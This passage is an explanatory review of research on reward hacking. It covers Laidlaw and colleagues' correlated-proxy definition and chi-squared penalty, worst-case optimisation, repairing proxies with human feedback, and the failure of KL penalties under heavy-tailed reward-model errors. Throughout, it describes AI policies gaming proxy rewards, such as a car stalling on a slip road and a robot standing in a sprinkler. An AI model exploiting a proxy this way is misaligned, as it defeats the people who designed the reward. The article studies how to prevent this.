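When developers train a language model on a learned reward, they usually subtract a KL penalty for moving away from the starting policy. Gao and colleagues found that this penalty acted much like stopping early, which leaves open whether any penalty can ensure that the true return rises. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan prove in *Correlated Proxies* that a penalty can ensure this under certain conditions. Their penalty uses a different measure of distance from KL, and its strength depends on how well the proxy tracks the true reward on a trusted base policy's behaviour.

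### A definition built on a base policy

The theorem came from a new definition of reward hacking. Laidlaw and colleagues think a good definition should distinguish reasonable proxies from rewards that have nothing to do with the goal. For example, optimising the negative of the true reward lowers the true return, but the negative was never a reasonable proxy. They also think the definition should say how low the true return must fall to count as hacking, since a mediocre outcome isn't necessarily caused by hacking.

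They argue that the 2022 definition is too restrictive to do this, because almost no useful proxy meets it when every policy is allowed. Other researchers had limited how much the proxy can differ from the true reward in any state, but in realistic cases of hacking the difference can be arbitrarily large in some states.

The new definition has two parts:

- A proxy is *r-correlated* if its correlation with the true reward is r, with r above 0, over the states and actions that the base policy visits.
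- Such a proxy is *hackable* if some policy that maximises it has a lower true return than the base policy.

One example is a simulated motorway where a few autonomous cars drive among human drivers. The true reward favours short journeys, and the proxy is the average speed of all cars. In ordinary driving, journeys get shorter as average speed rises. But a policy that maximises average speed stops an autonomous car on the slip road. The cars behind it wait forever, and traffic on the motorway moves fast because they can't join.

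The definition also applies to rewards learned from data. If a learned reward's average squared error on the base policy's behaviour is at most 10% of the true reward's variance, its correlation with the true reward is at least 0.9.

In exchange, the new definition covers far fewer comparisons. It compares only the base policy with the policies that maximise the proxy, while the 2022 definition covers every pair of policies in the set. One example in the two-state environment has true reward (0, 3, 2, 2), proxy (0, 3, 2, 3) and the coin-tossing policy as the base, with a correlation of 0.94. Steepest ascent on this proxy produced a Goodhart curve, but the true return still ended at 4.5, above the base policy's 3.5, so the proxy is not hackable under the new definition.

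The answer depends on the base policy. A base policy that switches every time never stays in either state, and the two rewards agree on everything it does, so their correlation is 1. Yet the proxy is now hackable, because maximising it lowers the true return from 5 to 4.5. The policy that maximises the proxy stays in state 1, which the base policy never does.

A definition based on correlation can also exclude a perfect proxy. For the true reward (0, 3, 2, 1), potential shaping with Φ = 6 in state 0 and −6 in state 1 gives the proxy (−3, −6, 11, 4). Every policy has the same return under both rewards. But their correlation under the coin-tossing policy is −0.03, so the definition does not count the shaped reward as a proxy.

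### From correlation to a guarantee

Theorem 5.1 of *Correlated Proxies* uses the *chi-squared divergence* between the visit counts of the new policy and those of the base policy, each scaled to sum to 1:

χ² = Σ (new − base)² / base

The sum runs over all states and actions. Adding 1 to the sum gives the coverage coefficient from the section on approximate proxies, with visit counts in place of response probabilities. The theorem applies only if the new policy does only things that the base policy sometimes does, since otherwise the divergence is infinite.

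Measure each reward in standard deviations from its average under the base policy. Let Z be the true reward and P the proxy on this scale. The proof then takes three lines:

1. P = r · Z + √(1 − r²) · E
2. proxy gain = r · (true gain) + √(1 − r²) · (average of E)
3. true gain ≥ [proxy gain − √(1 − r²) · √χ²] / r

The first line splits the proxy into a part that follows the true reward and a remainder E. Under the base policy, E has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and is uncorrelated with Z. The second line takes averages under the new policy. These are gains over the base policy, where the corresponding averages are all 0.

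The third line requires an upper bound on the average of E. That average is the sum of (new − base) · E, which is the dot product of the vectors √base · E and (new − base)/√base. The first vector has length 1 and the second has length √χ², so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the average of E is at most √χ².

Suppose the correlation is 0.8 and training raises the proxy return by 1.5 standard deviations. If χ² is 4, the true return rises by at least (1.5 − 0.6 × 2)/0.8 = 0.375 standard deviations. If χ² is 9, the bound is (1.5 − 0.6 × 3)/0.8 = −0.375, so the true return may have fallen.

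The theorem guarantees a gain when

(proxy gain) / √χ² > √(1 − r²).

This is the angle-based stopping rule again. The correlation r is the cosine of the angle θ between the two rewards, so √(1 − r²) is sin θ. The standardised proxy has size 1, and √χ² is the distance moved.

The new distance gives much more weight to changes in rare behaviour than the old one did. If an action accounts for 0.01% of the base policy's visits and training raises this to 1%, the action adds 0.98 to χ². The same increase of 0.99 percentage points adds only 0.0004 for an action that already accounts for 25% of visits. The ordinary distance between visit counts would count the two increases equally. The correlation depends very little on actions the base policy hardly ever takes, so a guarantee has to heavily penalise making them common.

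The largest true gain the bound can guarantee is smaller for a weakly correlated proxy, even though the bound divides by r. The proxy gain can't exceed √χ², so the guaranteed true gain is at most √χ² · (1 − √(1 − r²))/r. This limit is half of √χ² for a correlation of 0.8 and about a tenth of √χ² for a correlation of 0.2.

Since the designer can't observe the true return, Laidlaw and colleagues propose maximising the right-hand side of the inequality instead. In the proxy's own units, this means maximising

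(proxy return) − σ · √(1 − r²) · √χ²,

where σ is the proxy's standard deviation under the base policy. The base policy pays no penalty, so a policy that maximises this objective can't have a lower true return than the base policy.

### Why the theorem cannot promise improvement

The best policy under this objective may be the base policy itself. Theorem A.3 shows that for any correlation strictly between 0 and 1, there is an environment where some policy improves on the base policy under both rewards, but no policy has a positive lower bound.

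The r = 0.5 case of the proof is simple enough to check by hand. A system handles requests one at a time. It has no choice in a third of them. In the rest it can choose A or B, and the base policy picks each half the time, so the three outcomes (no choice, A and B) are equally likely.

| | A | B | No choice | Effect of always choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy | 1 | 0 | −1 | +0.33 |
| True reward in the proof | 1 | −1 | 0 | +0.67 |
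| Another possible true reward | 0 | 1 | −1 | −0.33 |

In the proof, always choosing A raises both the proxy and the true reward. But it lowers the reward in the last row, which has the same correlation of 0.5 with the proxy. A designer who knows only the proxy and the correlation can't tell which of these two rewards is the true one. Choosing B more often lowers the first reward instead, so without more information the only safe option is to stay with the base policy, and a better theorem couldn't change that.

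In the last row, the correlation comes entirely from requests that leave the system no choice. Both rewards are low for those requests, but the system can't influence how many it receives. This can also happen with language models, because some prompts lead to better answers than others. A reward model that only separates easy prompts from hard ones may correlate well with the true reward, yet it is useless for choosing between answers to the same prompt. Subtracting the average reward for each prompt, as Lee and colleagues do, removes this misleading part of the correlation.

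But the paper also proves that for any correlation between 0 and 1, there is an environment where maximising the penalised objective yields the best policy under the true reward.

### Why limiting action probabilities is not enough

The usual penalty for language models compares the probabilities that the trained and base policies give to each action, not how often they visit each state. In tasks with many steps, small differences in action probabilities can add up to very different results. Laidlaw and colleagues show this in a simulation of patients with type 1 diabetes, where the policy sets the insulin dose and the proxy prioritises saving money. One policy has action probabilities close to the base policy's but tends to give slightly less insulin, and over time the patient's typical glucose level moves far outside the healthy range.

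Theorem A.5 shows that the problem is general. Its proof uses a four-state environment. The table shows the case with a correlation of 0.8 and a discount factor of 0.99.

| State | True reward | Proxy reward | Visits, base policy | Visits, new policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 45% | 45% |
| 2 | −1 | −1 | 45% | 45% |
| 3 | 1 | −1 | 5% | 3.3% |
| 4 | −1 | 1 | 5% | 6.7% |

The system can move only from state 3 to state 4. The base policy makes this move with probability 1% at each step, and the new policy with probability 2%. The change raises the proxy return by 0.033 standard deviations and lowers the true return by the same amount. The KL divergence between the two policies' action probabilities, averaged over the new policy's visits, is only 0.00013.

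If the discount factor rises to 0.999 and the two probabilities fall to 0.1% and 0.2%, the visit counts, the proxy gain and the true loss hardly change, but the divergence between the actions falls to 0.000013. Whatever penalty on action probabilities a designer fixes in advance, it will be smaller than the proxy gain in an environment with a long enough horizon. The theorem covers any penalty that is an increasing function of an *f-divergence*, a family that includes KL and chi-squared.

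The chi-squared divergence between the visits to the four states is 0.011 in both cases. The penalty from Theorem 5.1 is 0.6 × √0.011 = 0.063, which exceeds the proxy gain of 0.033, so the change lowers the penalised objective.

Theorem A.5 rules out a single setting of the penalty on actions that works in every environment, although a designer who knows the environment may still find a setting that is strong enough there. For a given correlation, the chi-squared penalty on visits does have a single setting that works in every environment.

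For a language model that gives one answer to one prompt, comparing answer probabilities is the same as comparing visit counts, because the policy doesn't affect which prompt it receives. If each token counts as a separate action, the two KL divergences are still equal, because only one sequence of tokens leads to each partial answer. They can differ for agents that use tools or hold long conversations, because the environment may respond at random or reach the same state by several routes.

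### Results in five environments

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the different penalties in the motorway and glucose simulators and three other settings. One is a pandemic simulator, where the policy sets lockdown levels and the proxy ignores the political damage they cause. In another, a 1.4-billion-parameter language model learns from a 70-million-parameter proxy reward model, and an 8-billion-parameter reward model serves as the true reward. The last is a small grid where a robot waters tomatoes but can stand in a sprinkler that makes them all look watered.

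The algorithm can't calculate the divergence between visit counts directly in the simulators, so it trains a second neural network to distinguish the new policy's states and actions from the base policy's. This network's output estimates the logarithm of the ratio between the two visit counts, and the algorithm uses the estimate to reduce the reward for behaviour that the base policy rarely shows. Training alternates between this network and the policy.

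The table gives the median true return over five runs, with the best penalty strength for each method. Motorway and glucose scores are in thousands. The last column comes from training directly on the true reward.

| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | Chi-squared on actions | Chi-squared on visits | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
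| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | 16.94 | – |
| Tomato grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, every policy ended far below its base policy. The chi-squared penalty on visits improved on the base policy in every environment. It achieved about 85% of the gain from training on the true reward on the motorway and in the glucose simulator, but only 11% in the pandemic environment. A KL penalty on state visits alone did better there, with a score of −10.24. Penalties on actions made almost no difference in the pandemic environment and slightly lowered the glucose score.

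For the language model, chi-squared also gave more consistent results than KL. GPT-4o mini compared the trained models' answers with those of the base policy. With the chi-squared penalty, the trained model won 52% to 54% of comparisons in all five runs. With the KL penalty, it won only 12% in one run. KL grows with the logarithm of the ratio between new and old probabilities, while chi-squared grows with the ratio itself. This difference matters a lot when the proxy has rare large errors.

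The strength of each penalty in these results was chosen using the true reward, and the choice can matter a lot. On the motorway, a penalty at a quarter of the best strength gave a score of −54.35, almost as bad as no penalty. For the chi-squared penalty on visits, the best strength on the motorway, in the glucose simulator and on the tomato grid was 0.2 times the proxy's standard deviation. Theorem 5.1 supports a penalty this weak only if the correlation is at least 0.98.

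In practice, a strong penalty did not always prevent the policy from becoming worse than the base policy. In the glucose simulator, the strongest penalty equalled the proxy's standard deviation, which is large enough for the theorem to apply at any positive correlation. The theorem guarantees that a policy that exactly maximises the penalised objective is at least as good as the base policy. However, the trained policies had a median score of −113.3, compared with −72.6 for the base policy. This does not contradict the theorem, because the algorithm only estimates the penalty and training may not find the best policy.

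### The exact worst case

The true return can't always fall as low as the lower bound in Theorem 5.1. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) calculate the lowest true return that a given correlation allows, then train the policy to maximise it.

Their result has a simple geometric meaning. All rewards with correlation r lie at the same angle θ to the proxy. If the change of policy is at angle β to the proxy, the worst of these rewards leans directly away from the change and lies at angle β + θ to it. The worst-case gain, in standard deviations of the true reward, is therefore √χ² · cos(β + θ), or

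r · (proxy gain) − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − (proxy gain)²).

For a correlation of 0.8 and a proxy gain of 1.5, the two results compare as follows.

| χ² | Bound from Theorem 5.1 | Exact worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 2.25 | 0.75 | 1.20 |
| 4 | 0.375 | 0.41 |
| 6.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | −0.375 | −0.36 |

Both results guarantee a gain under the same condition. They differ most when the policy moves straight in the proxy's direction, as in the first row. Dividing the exact formula by r gives the proxy gain minus tan θ times the sideways distance. Karwowski and colleagues proposed this objective for searching all policies, but here the distances are chi-squared and measured from the base policy.

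Liu and colleagues trained policies in the same five environments and compared them with the original chi-squared method. They rescaled each reward, and the table shows gains over the base policy, which therefore scores 0 throughout.

| Environment | Chi-squared penalty: true reward | Chi-squared penalty: worst case | Worst-case training: true reward | Worst-case training: worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
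| Motorway | 16.9 | −19,600 | 12.7 | −268 |
| Pandemic | −1.0 | −5.3 million | 1.3 | −63 |
| Glucose | 6,000 | −27.5 | 6,300 | −1.7 |
| Language model | 8.3 | −1.8 | 5.4 | −0.1 |
| Tomato grid | 6.3 | −1.5 | 4.6 | −1.4 |

Worst-case training improved the worst case in every environment but lowered true reward in three of them. Some of the improvement came from more thorough training of the network that compares the two policies. With this change alone, the original method's worst case on the tomato grid was −1.1, which was better than the worst case under worst-case training.

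Every worst case in the table is negative, so the correlation does not guarantee that any of these policies improves on the base policy, although nearly all of them did. Exact optimisation of the worst case could not have given a value below 0, because the base policy itself scores 0. The real worst cases may be lower than those in the table, because the calculation leaves out behaviour that the base policy never showed, and the correlation does not limit the true reward of that behaviour.

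Part of the difficulty is that the worst case covers every reward function with the right correlation, including implausible ones. Liu and colleagues therefore tried a version that considers only weighted sums of known features, such as speed, acceleration and the gap between cars, with no negative weights. With the proxy's own features, the worst case was positive on the motorway (0.20) and in the pandemic (0.65). It fell to −0.12 and −0.17 when they used the true reward's features, some of which the proxy had left out, so the guarantee did not extend to rewards that depend on missing features.

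Both methods also need a value for the correlation. A designer could estimate it by asking experts to score a sample of the base policy's behaviour, and a value that is too low only makes the method more cautious. Liu and colleagues instead tried several values and kept the one whose trained policy performed best in the worst case. They chose 0.3 for the motorway and 0.9 for glucose, for example. This search can find a policy that scores well, but it provides no evidence that the true reward is that closely correlated with the proxy. They acknowledge there is no principled way to choose the best value.

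### Repairing the proxy instead

If the base policy is poor, staying close to it limits how good the trained policy can become. A weaker penalty allows more improvement but also more hacking. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* therefore uses the base policy as a point of comparison and corrects the proxy itself. The method repeats four steps:

1. Train a policy on the current proxy.
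2. Collect examples of behaviour from this policy and from the base policy.
3. Ask people which example they prefer in each pair.
4. Learn a correction to the original proxy that explains all the preferences so far.

The correction has to be selective, because many different changes to the proxy could explain the same preference. The training objective discourages any change where the original proxy already matches people's preferences, and elsewhere it favours lowering the reward of the worse example over raising that of the better one. This suits proxies that overrate bad behaviour, as in many known cases of reward hacking.

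Theorem 4.3 of the paper states that if retraining on the repaired proxy produces the same policy as before, that policy is at least as good as the base policy under the true reward. The proof assumes that people judge each example by its regret, meaning the true return lost through its suboptimal actions. A policy that maximises the repaired proxy has no regret under that proxy, so the base policy's examples never rank above its own. The repaired proxy matches every human preference, so people never prefer the base policy's examples either. The policy's examples therefore have no more true regret than the base policy's, and its average true return is at least as high.

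This result doesn't require the policy to stay near the base policy, or the proxy to correlate with the true reward. However, it assumes that people compare every possible pair of examples without error, that training finds the best policy for each proxy, and that the repaired proxy fits every preference. It doesn't guarantee that the policy will ever stop changing, or that it will be strictly better than the base policy.

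The paper also bounds the total regret of a variant that explores more widely. If the true return is a weighted sum of known features and people's choices follow a standard model of noisy preferences, total regret over T rounds grows no faster than roughly √T, so average regret per round shrinks towards zero. The bound doesn't apply to the experiments, which used the simpler method without this extra exploration.

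The experiments covered the motorway, pandemic, glucose and tomato environments, with a harder layout for the tomatoes. A program supplied the preferences by comparing total true rewards, with some random errors, so the experiments did not meet the assumptions of Theorem 4.3 either. The repaired proxies nevertheless produced policies that beat the base policy in all four environments. They also outperformed penalties on visits, even though the researchers used the true reward to choose the best version of those penalties. In every environment except the motorway, the method was significantly better than each alternative after at least one round of feedback.

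The method still matched or beat the alternatives when the base policy was a randomly initialised network, which suggests a base policy can be useful for comparison even when it is too poor to imitate. But a repaired proxy can still fail under more optimisation. The true return eventually fell when a policy was trained on the repaired glucose proxy for longer than during the repair.

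## How do rare large errors in the proxy change the outcome?

A KL penalty grows only with the logarithm of how much more common a response becomes. A policy can therefore make a very rare response thousands of times more common with little penalty, as long as the response stays uncommon overall. If the proxy greatly overestimates the reward for that response, the gain in proxy reward may far outweigh the penalty. Whether such responses exist depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

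Write the proxy reward U of a response as its true reward V plus an error X:

U = V + X

The *tail* of the error is the probability that X exceeds x, for large x. The error is *light-tailed* if this probability shrinks at least as fast as e^(−ax) for some a > 0, and *heavy-tailed* if it shrinks more slowly than every such exponential. A normal distribution is light-tailed, and a *power law* such as 1/x² is heavy-tailed.

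Suppose the true reward V and the error X are independent and both follow a standard normal distribution. By symmetry, each accounts for half of the proxy reward on average, so a response with proxy reward u has an expected true reward of u/2. Choosing responses with higher proxy rewards therefore always raises the expected true reward, though only by half the gain in proxy reward.

Other errors have different effects. Suppose half of all responses have a true reward of 1 and the rest have 0. The table gives the share of responses with a true reward of 1 among those whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold.

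| Tail of the error | Above 2 | Above 5 | Above 10 | Above 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard normal | 87% | 99% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| Exponential, e^(−x) | 73% | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Power law, 1/x² for x above 1 | 80% | 61% | 55% | 50.5% |

To pass a threshold of 10, a bad response needs an error above 10 and a good one needs an error above 9. With normal errors, an error above 10 is about 15,000 times less likely than one above 9, so nearly every response that passes is good. With the power law, the probabilities are 1/100 and 1/81, so passing the threshold is only weak evidence that a response is good.

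Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved general versions of the first and last rows for errors that are independent of the true reward. Theorem 5 covers errors with a regular kind of heavy tail, sufficiently heavier than that of the true reward. As the threshold rises, the expected true reward of the responses above it returns to the average for all responses. Theorem 6 covers errors whose tail is light enough that, as x grows, errors above x + 1 become negligibly rare compared with errors above x. The expected true reward then rises without limit, provided the true reward has no upper bound. The paper calls the first outcome *catastrophic Goodhart*, although the term means that extreme optimisation achieves nothing, not that it causes a disaster.

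### Weak and strong Goodhart laws

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) examines the correlation between the proxy and the true reward among the highest-scoring options in the same model. Selecting more strictly is useless under a *weak* Goodhart law, where this correlation falls to zero, and harmful under a *strong* one, where it becomes negative.

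The power law in the table shows how the relationship can reverse. With a tail of 1/x², an error known to exceed x is 2x on average. Among responses that score above 10, the bad ones therefore average 20 and the good ones average 1 + 2 × 9 = 19. Raising the threshold removes a larger share of the good responses than of the bad.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang worked out several combinations, again with independent errors.

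| True reward | Error | Correlation among the highest scores |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | Exponential | Exactly zero above some threshold |
| Normal | Normal | Falls to zero very slowly |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | Power law | Becomes negative |
| Power law | Power law with a lighter tail | Approaches 1 |
| Power law | Power law with a heavier tail | Becomes negative |

A high overall correlation between the proxy and the true reward gives little protection in the third row. El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that with a correlation of ρ, selection can become counterproductive once the selected fraction falls to about √(1/ρ² − 1). For a correlation of 0.99, that fraction is 14%. Safely selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. With normal errors and a correlation of 0.99, they find no problem until the selected fraction falls to about one in 50 billion.

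### Why a KL penalty can fail

Theorem 1 of Kwa and colleagues states that for any heavy-tailed distribution, there is another with an arbitrarily high mean and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the first. To construct it, take all outcomes above a high threshold t and scale up their total probability to c/t. These outcomes are all larger than t, so the mean rises by at least about c. The KL divergence is at most about

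(c/t) · log(1/P(X > t)).

Each unit of gain therefore requires a KL divergence of at most about log(1/P(X > t))/t. A tail is heavy exactly when this ratio tends to zero as t grows.

Suppose the proxy reward under the base policy exceeds x with probability 1/x², for x above 1. It then exceeds one million once in a trillion responses. A policy that raises this probability to 1 in 100,000, and otherwise behaves like the base policy, raises the mean proxy reward by about 20, because rewards above one million average two million. Its KL divergence from the base policy is 0.00015. Choosing the better of two samples gives a KL divergence of 0.19, over a thousand times as much.

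With an exponential tail of e^(−x), the same construction has a KL divergence of about 10 for a gain of 10, no matter how high the threshold is. Theorem 2 shows that for light tails in general, limiting the KL divergence limits the gain, and the gain shrinks to zero as the divergence does. For a standard normal reward, the largest possible gain at a KL divergence of K is √(2K), which is 0.017 when K is 0.00015.

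Theorem 3 extends the first result to language models. A model adds one token at a time to a text, and the reward depends only on the finished text, so any change in the probabilities of finished texts corresponds to a policy for choosing tokens. Together, the three theorems imply the main result: if the true reward is light-tailed and the errors make the proxy heavy-tailed, some policies have an unlimited proxy reward, almost no KL divergence from the base policy and no more true reward than the base policy. In the example, if the true reward is standard normal, the policy can raise or lower its mean by at most 0.017.

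This protection against harm disappears if the true reward has a heavy *lower* tail. Theorem 1 then applies to losses as well as gains, so a policy that very rarely causes an extreme disaster can have a very low true return and still be close to the base policy in KL divergence.

Theorem 4 gives the conditions under which a KL penalty works. The penalised objective is

(proxy return) − β · (KL divergence),

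where β sets the strength of the penalty. If V and X are independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper bound, the true return of the best policy rises without limit as β falls to zero. The published proof is circular, but a short argument gives the result. The best policy multiplies the base probability of each response by a factor proportional to e^(U/β), which equals e^(V/β) · e^(X/β). Because V and X are independent, the second factor has no effect on the distribution of V. The policy therefore favours high true rewards as strongly as if it had optimised them directly. With standard normal V and X, the true return is 1/β, so lowering β from 0.5 to 0.1 raises it from 2 to 10.

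This argument requires tails that shrink faster than every exponential, which is a stronger condition than the usual definition of a light tail. If the proxy has a tail of e^(−x), the penalised objective has no maximum when β ≤ 1, and if the proxy is heavy-tailed, it has none for any β.

### Errors that depend on quality

Light tails guarantee much less if the size of the error depends on the true reward. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the true reward is standard normal. If it lies between −1 and 1, the proxy adds a normal error with variance 4. Otherwise, the proxy is exactly right. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of true reward. Yet nearly all responses with extreme proxy rewards are mediocre, because a large error is much more likely than an equally large true reward. As the threshold rises, the expected true reward approaches 1 and goes no higher.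 (The paper gives the limit as 0, but among mediocre responses, those with true rewards near 1 need the smallest errors to pass.)

Gao and colleagues found that the true reward eventually fell as they optimised learned proxies. Theorem 4 would rule this out if the proxy's errors were light-tailed and independent of the true reward. Dependence between the error and the true reward could explain this apparent conflict. Kwa and colleagues suggest that responses with high errors may have features that make them worse.

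Optimising a proxy can also be harmful, rather than just useless, when the error depends on the true reward. In Theorem 6 of El-Mhamdi and Hoang, the error has a mean of zero and the same variance at every level of true reward, but its tail becomes heavier as the true reward gets worse. The highest proxy rewards then come mostly from options with very low true reward, and the expected true reward falls without limit as selection gets stricter.

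Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, analyse two kinds of dependence. In the first, the true reward and the error are jointly normal, with variances a and b and covariance c. Among options whose proxy reward exceeds a high threshold m, the expected true reward is about

m · (a + c) / (a + b + 2c).

They assume that a is greater than b, so this grows with m. They call the result *benign* because the true reward rises without limit, even though its correlation with the proxy among the highest scores tends to zero.

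Without that assumption, the true reward can fall. For example, if a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the expected true reward is −m/4. The covariance between the true reward and the proxy is a + c, which is −0.5 in this example. For jointly normal rewards, stricter selection therefore increases the expected true reward whenever the proxy is positively correlated with the true reward.

In the second case, the true reward follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1. The error has a power-law tail and tends to be largest when the true reward is close to zero. As the threshold rises, the expected true reward falls to zero, its lowest possible value. If the error exceeds x with probability 1/x², the expected true reward above a threshold of 100 is about 1/10,000. With a lighter tail of 1/x⁴, it is about 1/100,000,000.

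Majka and El-Mhamdi conclude that lighter tails make the effect worse, but that conclusion depends on measuring optimisation by the threshold, because fewer options pass the same threshold when the tail is lighter. In this example, selecting the top fraction f leaves an expected true reward of about f, whatever the power-law exponent.

The meanings of "weak" and "strong" also changed between 2024 and 2025. Under the 2025 definitions, a weak law keeps the true reward below its maximum and a strong law drives it to its minimum. The independent power-law error in the first table, which returns the true reward to its average, is strong by the 2024 definition but only weak by the 2025 one.

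### Do reward models have heavy-tailed errors?

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models in 2024, a Pythia-based model with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling 7B-alpha with 7 billion. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens. They also used Starling to score 16,000 shorter texts generated by the language model Llama 7B-chat.

The Pythia rewards and Starling's rewards for the generated texts were roughly normal. Starling's rewards for random tokens had heavier tails than a normal distribution. Among the highest values, a standard estimate of the tail was consistent with a power law of about 1/x⁵, but the estimate fluctuated when more values were included, and the data were also consistent with a light tail. The generated texts are the more relevant test, because no developer would use random tokens as a base policy.

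Ordinary sampling rarely finds extreme cases, so the experiments also included an automated search for sequences that Starling scored highly. A policy that produced the highest-scoring sequence found 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 from Llama, but its reward would be less than 0.03 higher. Best-of-N sampling with the same KL divergence would choose from about 1.7 million responses, which should raise the reward much more. The search found no way to reach an extreme reward with a small KL divergence, though it covered only a small part of the possible sequences.

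Later measurements of ordinary outputs gave similar results. In *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, Li, Qian and Mou (2026) used the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2 to score completions of partial answers to competition mathematics problems. In their two main examples, each with 5,000 samples, the top 20% of scores closely matched the tail of a normal distribution. Nine further examples looked similar.

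Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, also describe open reward models as approximately light-tailed on ordinary prompts. But when they trained a language model to exploit the reward model Li and colleagues had used, the 8-billion-parameter version of Skywork-Reward-V2, the reward scores developed a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution. The two results are compatible because the theorems concern the base policy's rewards, and the heavier tail came from a policy trained to find the reward model's weaknesses.

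Estimating tails is also error-prone. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, compared the toxicity scores of texts from several language models. With 2,000 prompts, adding noise to one model's inputs seemed to change the tail substantially, but with 30,000 the difference almost disappeared. The scores, which lie between 0 and 1, at first appeared heavy-tailed but were light-tailed after a transformation that removed those limits. A third apparent effect existed at only one threshold. Zhou did not test reward models but considers the results consistent with the 2024 finding.

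Definitions of a heavy tail also differ. In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) found that tail estimates varied widely across 500 prompts. But they scaled rewards between 0 and 1 and called a tail heavy if many responses scored close to 1, so their estimates don't measure rare, enormous rewards.

All the reward-model tests measured the proxy reward, not its error. If the error is independent of the true reward, a light-tailed proxy implies a light-tailed error. If the two are dependent, large errors may not show in the proxy reward. For example, a response with a true reward of −1,000 and an error of +1,000 has an ordinary proxy reward of 0. El-Mhamdi and Hoang think this pattern is plausible for algorithms that perform normally in tests but do great harm once people use them.

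A simulated recommendation system illustrates the risk. Users' tastes drift towards what they have already seen, and the proxy underestimates how quickly this happens. Across 100,000 versions of the system, the proxy had a correlation of 0.8 with real user satisfaction. The version with the best proxy score had a real satisfaction score of 986, while the highest real score was 56,539. However, the satisfaction formula divides by the squared distance between the user's taste and the recommendation, plus a tiny constant. Near-perfect matches therefore get enormous scores, so extreme values are largely built into the example.

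### Bounded rewards

A language model has a limited context and can produce only finitely many texts, so its reward has a maximum and is never heavy-tailed in the strict sense. Kwa and colleagues therefore treat a reward as heavy-tailed in practice if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well.

The protection from capping a proxy depends on the size of the cap. Suppose the proxy follows the 1/x² law but a developer caps it. A policy can make the capped value more common to raise the proxy's mean by about 10.

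| Cap | Probability under the base policy | Probability needed | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 0.60 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1% | 0.08 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 100,000 | 0.00015 |

A cap of 10 would rule out such a gain, but capping can distort the proxy. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, whose real profits and losses are heavy-tailed. If its reward is capped, the agent has no reason to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

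A bounded reward can also pass every sampling test and still be easy to exploit. Suppose a reward model's scores are normally distributed, except that one response in a billion scores one million. A test with 16,000 samples would almost certainly miss these responses. Yet a policy that produced them once in 100,000 attempts would raise the mean score by 10, at a KL divergence of 0.00008. The risk therefore depends on how large the rare errors are compared with the logarithm of their rarity, which a light-tailed sample doesn't show.

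### Would training find these policies?

The theorems show that harmful or useless policies exist close to the base policy, but they don't show that training will find them. If a response appears once in a trillion samples, a training run with ten million samples will almost certainly not include it. Kwa and colleagues think the KL divergence and the proxy reward are more likely to both grow during training, in which case the true reward may grow too.

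But a heavy tail also contains less extreme errors, which training can find. Under the 1/x² law, about ten of the ten million samples would have proxy rewards above 1,000. Making such responses appear 1% of the time would raise the mean proxy reward by about 20 at a KL divergence of only 0.08. Training could then find larger errors from this starting point.

Kwa and colleagues also argue informally that the true return will probably end up near its original level if developers hold the KL divergence at a fixed value. In their toy model, a policy can change the quality of its ordinary responses, how often it exploits errors and how large those errors are. Larger errors raise the proxy return but use up some of the permitted divergence. Once the errors are very large, sacrificing quality to free up divergence for them lowers the proxy return much less than exploiting errors less often would.

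Zhang and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on deliberately heavy-tailed rewards. They took the scores from a small reward model and evaluated the language model with a stronger reward model. To make large training scores more extreme without changing their order, they raised each score's absolute value to the power of 6, 8 or 10 and kept its sign. With a KL penalty, the score from the stronger reward model rose at first and then collapsed as the policy moved away from its starting point.

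They compared this with penalties based on *Rényi divergence*, a family that includes KL at order 1 and equals log(1 + χ²) at order 2. Higher orders penalise large increases in probability more heavily. In the example with a KL divergence of 0.00015, the divergence of order 2 is 4.6. With orders from 2 to 10, the stronger model's score generally rose and then levelled off. However, the main experiments used the same penalty coefficient for every order. Rényi divergence never decreases as the order rises, so the higher orders also imposed a stronger penalty. The experiments do not show how much of the improvement came from the stronger penalty.

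Zhang and colleagues also prove that capping the Rényi divergence of any order above 1 limits the gain in proxy reward for a large class of heavy tails, those that shrink at least as fast as exp(−(x/K)^θ) for some positive K and θ. This class excludes power laws such as 1/x². The theorem limits only the gain in proxy reward, so it rules out unlimited exploitation of errors but doesn't guarantee any gain in true reward.

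## When does an imperfect right-or-wrong check still train correct answers?

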